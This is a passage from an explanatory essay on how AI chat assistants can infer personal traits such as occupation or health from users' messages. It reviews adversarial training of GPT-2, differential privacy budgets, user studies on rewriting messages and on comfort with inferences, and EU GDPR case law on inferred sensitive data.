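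Even the training session could cause trouble, because the manager might ask for the certificate or record the day as paid training instead of leave. Two follow-up questions are too few to show whether an assistant can keep such a story consistent for months.

### Hiding the speaker inside the model

Earlier researchers tried to keep personal facts out of a chatbot's activations. Li, Song and Fan (2022), in *You Don't Know My Favorite Color*, started with a version of GPT-2 they had trained on conversations between people playing assigned characters. A small separate network used the activations for a single message to pick the matching fact about the speaker, such as "I am a vegan", from 4,332 possibilities. It was right 37.6% of the time, compared with 0.7% for always choosing the most common fact.

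They then retrained the chatbot alongside a practice attacker. The chatbot still learned to predict the next word, but training also penalised it when its activations helped the practice attacker. It also pushed that attacker's guesses towards equal probabilities for all the facts. A new attacker trained on the resulting activations was right only 0.5% of the time and gave the same answer for 82% of messages. In the sample conversation, it kept guessing that the speaker's favourite colour was blue. The retraining hardly reduced the quality of the chatbot's replies.

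This protects against someone who obtains the activations but not the text. Anyone with the chat log can still read that the speaker is a vegan. The test covered one message at a time, so it doesn't rule out weak traces that add up over many messages. A modern assistant is supposed to use what it knows about the user, so it is hard to remove that information from its activations without making the assistant less useful.

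### What differential privacy guarantees

None of the methods so far comes with a guarantee against a better guesser. Differential privacy does. In the version that suits chat, a program on the user's device randomly alters each text before sending it. For any two texts x and y that the user might have written, and any output z, the program M must satisfy:

P(M(x) = z) ≤ e^ε × P(M(y) = z)

Some versions of the rule add a small allowance for failure. The number ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means stronger protection. The rule holds for every pair of texts, including one by a nurse and one by someone else, so no output can have a likelihood ratio above e^ε, however clever the listener is and whatever else they know.

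In the survey that flips each answer with probability 1/6, a "yes" is five times as likely from someone whose true answer is yes as from someone whose true answer is no, so ε = ln 5, or about 1.6. Publishing a second, separately randomised answer from the same person doubles the budget to 3.2 and raises the possible ratio to 25. Meisenbacher, Lee and Matthes (2025) explain the general rule, called composition, in *Spend Your Budget Wisely*. Using a method n times with a budget of ε each time gives a guarantee of only nε. A ten-word message that uses ε for each word therefore has a budget of 10ε, and the total grows with each message a person sends.

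Differential privacy keeps a running total of the privacy loss, but it is hard to apply to chat. If a listener starts with a 2% estimate that the speaker has some attribute, keeping that estimate below 20% requires a total privacy budget of about 2.5. Spread evenly over 100 messages, that is 0.025 each, so no message can change the listener's odds by more than a factor of about 1.025. Whatever the assistant receives when the nurse asks about insoles must then be almost equally likely to arrive when someone asks for a poem about Norway, which leaves the assistant unable to tell the requests apart well enough to answer usefully.

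Researchers therefore use much larger budgets. Li, Grivet Sébert and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Theoretical Bounds*, show how six rewriting methods changed a short product review whose author asked readers not to share their name or email address. With ε = 10, one method returned nothing and most of the others returned nonsense. Yet a budget of 10 is already too large to guarantee much privacy, because it allows a single message to raise an observer's belief from 2% to 99.8%. With ε = 1,000, one method returned the review unchanged apart from capital letters, while others still returned nonsense.

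The budget, ε, is only an upper limit on the leak, which may be far smaller. To measure the actual leak, Li, Grivet Sébert and colleagues have an attacker pick the original text out of a set of candidates after seeing the altered version. They found that methods with similar budgets can differ greatly in how often the attacker succeeds, so comparing two products by their advertised ε is unreliable.

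Weakening the guarantee so that it applies fully only to texts with similar meanings makes it more practical. A reader might then be unable to tell "nurse" from "paramedic" but could easily tell either from "accountant", so this does little for someone hiding a job in health care. Meisenbacher and colleagues tried dividing the privacy budget unevenly, altering revealing words more and harmless words less. Compared with an even split, this generally improved privacy against their simulated attacks but nearly always made the text less useful and less coherent. It also relies on knowing which words are revealing, and in the nurse's messages the clue is often the whole situation.

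### What people can do for themselves

People can protect themselves by watching what they write only if they know which remarks give them away. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) asked 240 Americans to read four short texts each and judge which of eight attributes a language model could infer. They spotted the right attribute 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random answers. They recognised clues to location up to two-thirds of the time but clues to occupation only 21% of the time, so the nurse probably wouldn't notice that mentioning the insoles was a clue to occupation.

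The researchers then told participants which attribute each text revealed and asked them to rewrite the text to hide it. Only 28% of the rewrites worked, compared with 50% of ChatGPT's when it had the same information. Rescriber, a tool that looks for explicit personal details, succeeded with 24% of texts when it replaced the details with placeholders and 12% when it made them vaguer. Both Rescriber figures count only the texts in which it found such details.

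People often reworded a message without removing the clue. For example, a taxi driver's remark that people "respected me driving them around more" was changed to say that people took the writer more seriously "when I gave them rides", and the model still inferred the job. The next table shows how well five strategies worked in 124 rewrites that the researchers examined closely.

| Strategy | Share of rewrites using it | Share of those that worked |
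|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | 60% | 37% |
| Leaving something out | 33% | 63% |
| Using a more general term | 19% | 67% |
| Adding ambiguity | 11% | 71% |
| Adding something false or irrelevant | 10% | 58% |

The success rates overstate how well rewriting works in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately picked roughly equal numbers of successful and failed rewrites. Only 14 of the rewrites added ambiguity, so that strategy's first-place ranking is weak evidence that it works best. But rephrasing, the most popular strategy, is clearly a poor choice. The participants also had an easier task than real users, who have to protect many attributes over many messages without being warned which one is at risk.

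Not everyone wants to prevent these inferences. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, showed 18 regular ChatGPT users what a model could infer from their chat histories. Each rated up to twelve inferences, half they chose themselves and half the system picked as especially sensitive. The average comfort rating was 4 out of 5, and participants reported more curiosity than distress. Still, 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference.

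Participants were least comfortable with inferences that felt both intrusive and surprising, which averaged 1.7 for comfort. Inaccurate inferences caused discomfort slightly more often than accurate ones (22 of the 215 inferences, compared with 15). After the system inferred a habit from a single request, one participant wanted to be able to tell it, "I only asked you one time".

Comfort depended heavily on who used the inference. It averaged 3.75 when the AI company used it to improve the conversation, 2.6 when advertisers used it, and 2.3 when outside apps used it to act for the user. Contextual integrity predicts this, since the inference is the same and only the information flow changes. The eighteen participants knew a lot about AI and agreed to upload their chats, so they can't represent the public and may be more relaxed than most people. Still, their answers suggest that a single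 switch for memory is too crude, because many people would accept a guess that improves a reply but object to an advertiser using the same guess.

### Inferred traits in EU law

The GDPR defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". This definition covers conclusions about people as well as facts they supply. In *Nowak* (2017), the Court of Justice held that personal data includes opinions and assessments, such as an examiner's comments on an exam script. If a company records that an account holder is probably a nurse, the record is personal data even if the guess is wrong. The GDPR doesn't apply to a friend who draws the same conclusion in private life.

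Article 9 gives some personal data stronger protection. It bans organisations from processing data that reveals ethnic origin, political opinions, religion or trade union membership, or that concerns health or sexual orientation, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. It also covers genetic data and some biometric data, but not occupation, age or income, so the guess about the nurse has only the ordinary protection.

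The main ruling on inferred sensitive data is case C-184/20, from August 2022. A Lithuanian anti-corruption law required certain officials to declare their interests, and an ethics commission published part of each declaration online, including the name of the official's spouse or partner. Readers can often deduce sexual orientation from a partner's name. The Court ruled that publishing data that can indirectly reveal sexual orientation counts as processing special-category data.

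The Court later said, in a 2023 case about Meta, that the ban applies even if the revealed information is incorrect or the company did not set out to obtain it. In the 2024 *Lindenapotheke* case, it treated orders for pharmacy-only medicines as health data, even though a customer might be buying for someone else.

None of these rulings sets how probable an inference must be. A request to store insulin surely concerns health, but a request for an unsweetened drink also makes diabetes slightly more likely. If any increase in probability were enough, nearly every chat log would be special-category data and the stronger protection would lose its purpose. But if only near-certainty counted, a company could hold hundreds of weak clues and deny having health data until it combined them. Courts have not yet decided how probable is enough for conversations.

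The legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) that classifying inferences as personal data gives people little control over them. They said data protection law focuses mainly on the data that goes in, and that earlier judgments left it unclear how far people can see, correct or challenge the conclusions drawn from it. They proposed requiring companies to justify high-risk inferences in advance by explaining why the source data is an acceptable basis, why the inference is relevant, and whether the method is reliable. People could then contest unreasonable inferences.

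In *Opinions Can Be Incorrect (In Our Opinion)!* (2020), Dara Hallinan and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argue that the GDPR's accuracy requirement already applies to opinions about people, so a badly founded inference can break the law even without a new legal right. In the *SCHUFA* case of 2023, the Court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. The person scored then has the safeguards that apply to such decisions.

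Both sides have a point, but the reply is strongest for wrong inferences. A hospital receptionist whom a company has recorded as a nurse can demand a correction. Someone whose pregnancy or illness the company has guessed correctly has nothing to correct, and must rely on the rules about consent, purpose and objection, or on Article 9. Requiring a justification in advance, as Wachter and Mittelstadt propose, would protect that person better.

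The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. A leaked draft would have limited Article 9 to data that reveals a sensitive trait directly, which would have undone much of C-184/20, but the published proposal left that change out. The proposal would allow some leftover special-category data in the development and operation of AI systems, subject to safeguards. It would also specify that information isn't personal data for an organisation with no reasonable means of identifying the person, even if another organisation could. Some redacted chat logs could then fall outside the GDPR for the companies that receive them.

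In February 2026, the EU's data protection authorities urged lawmakers to reject the new definition of personal data. The amendments can take effect only if the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, agree on a text.
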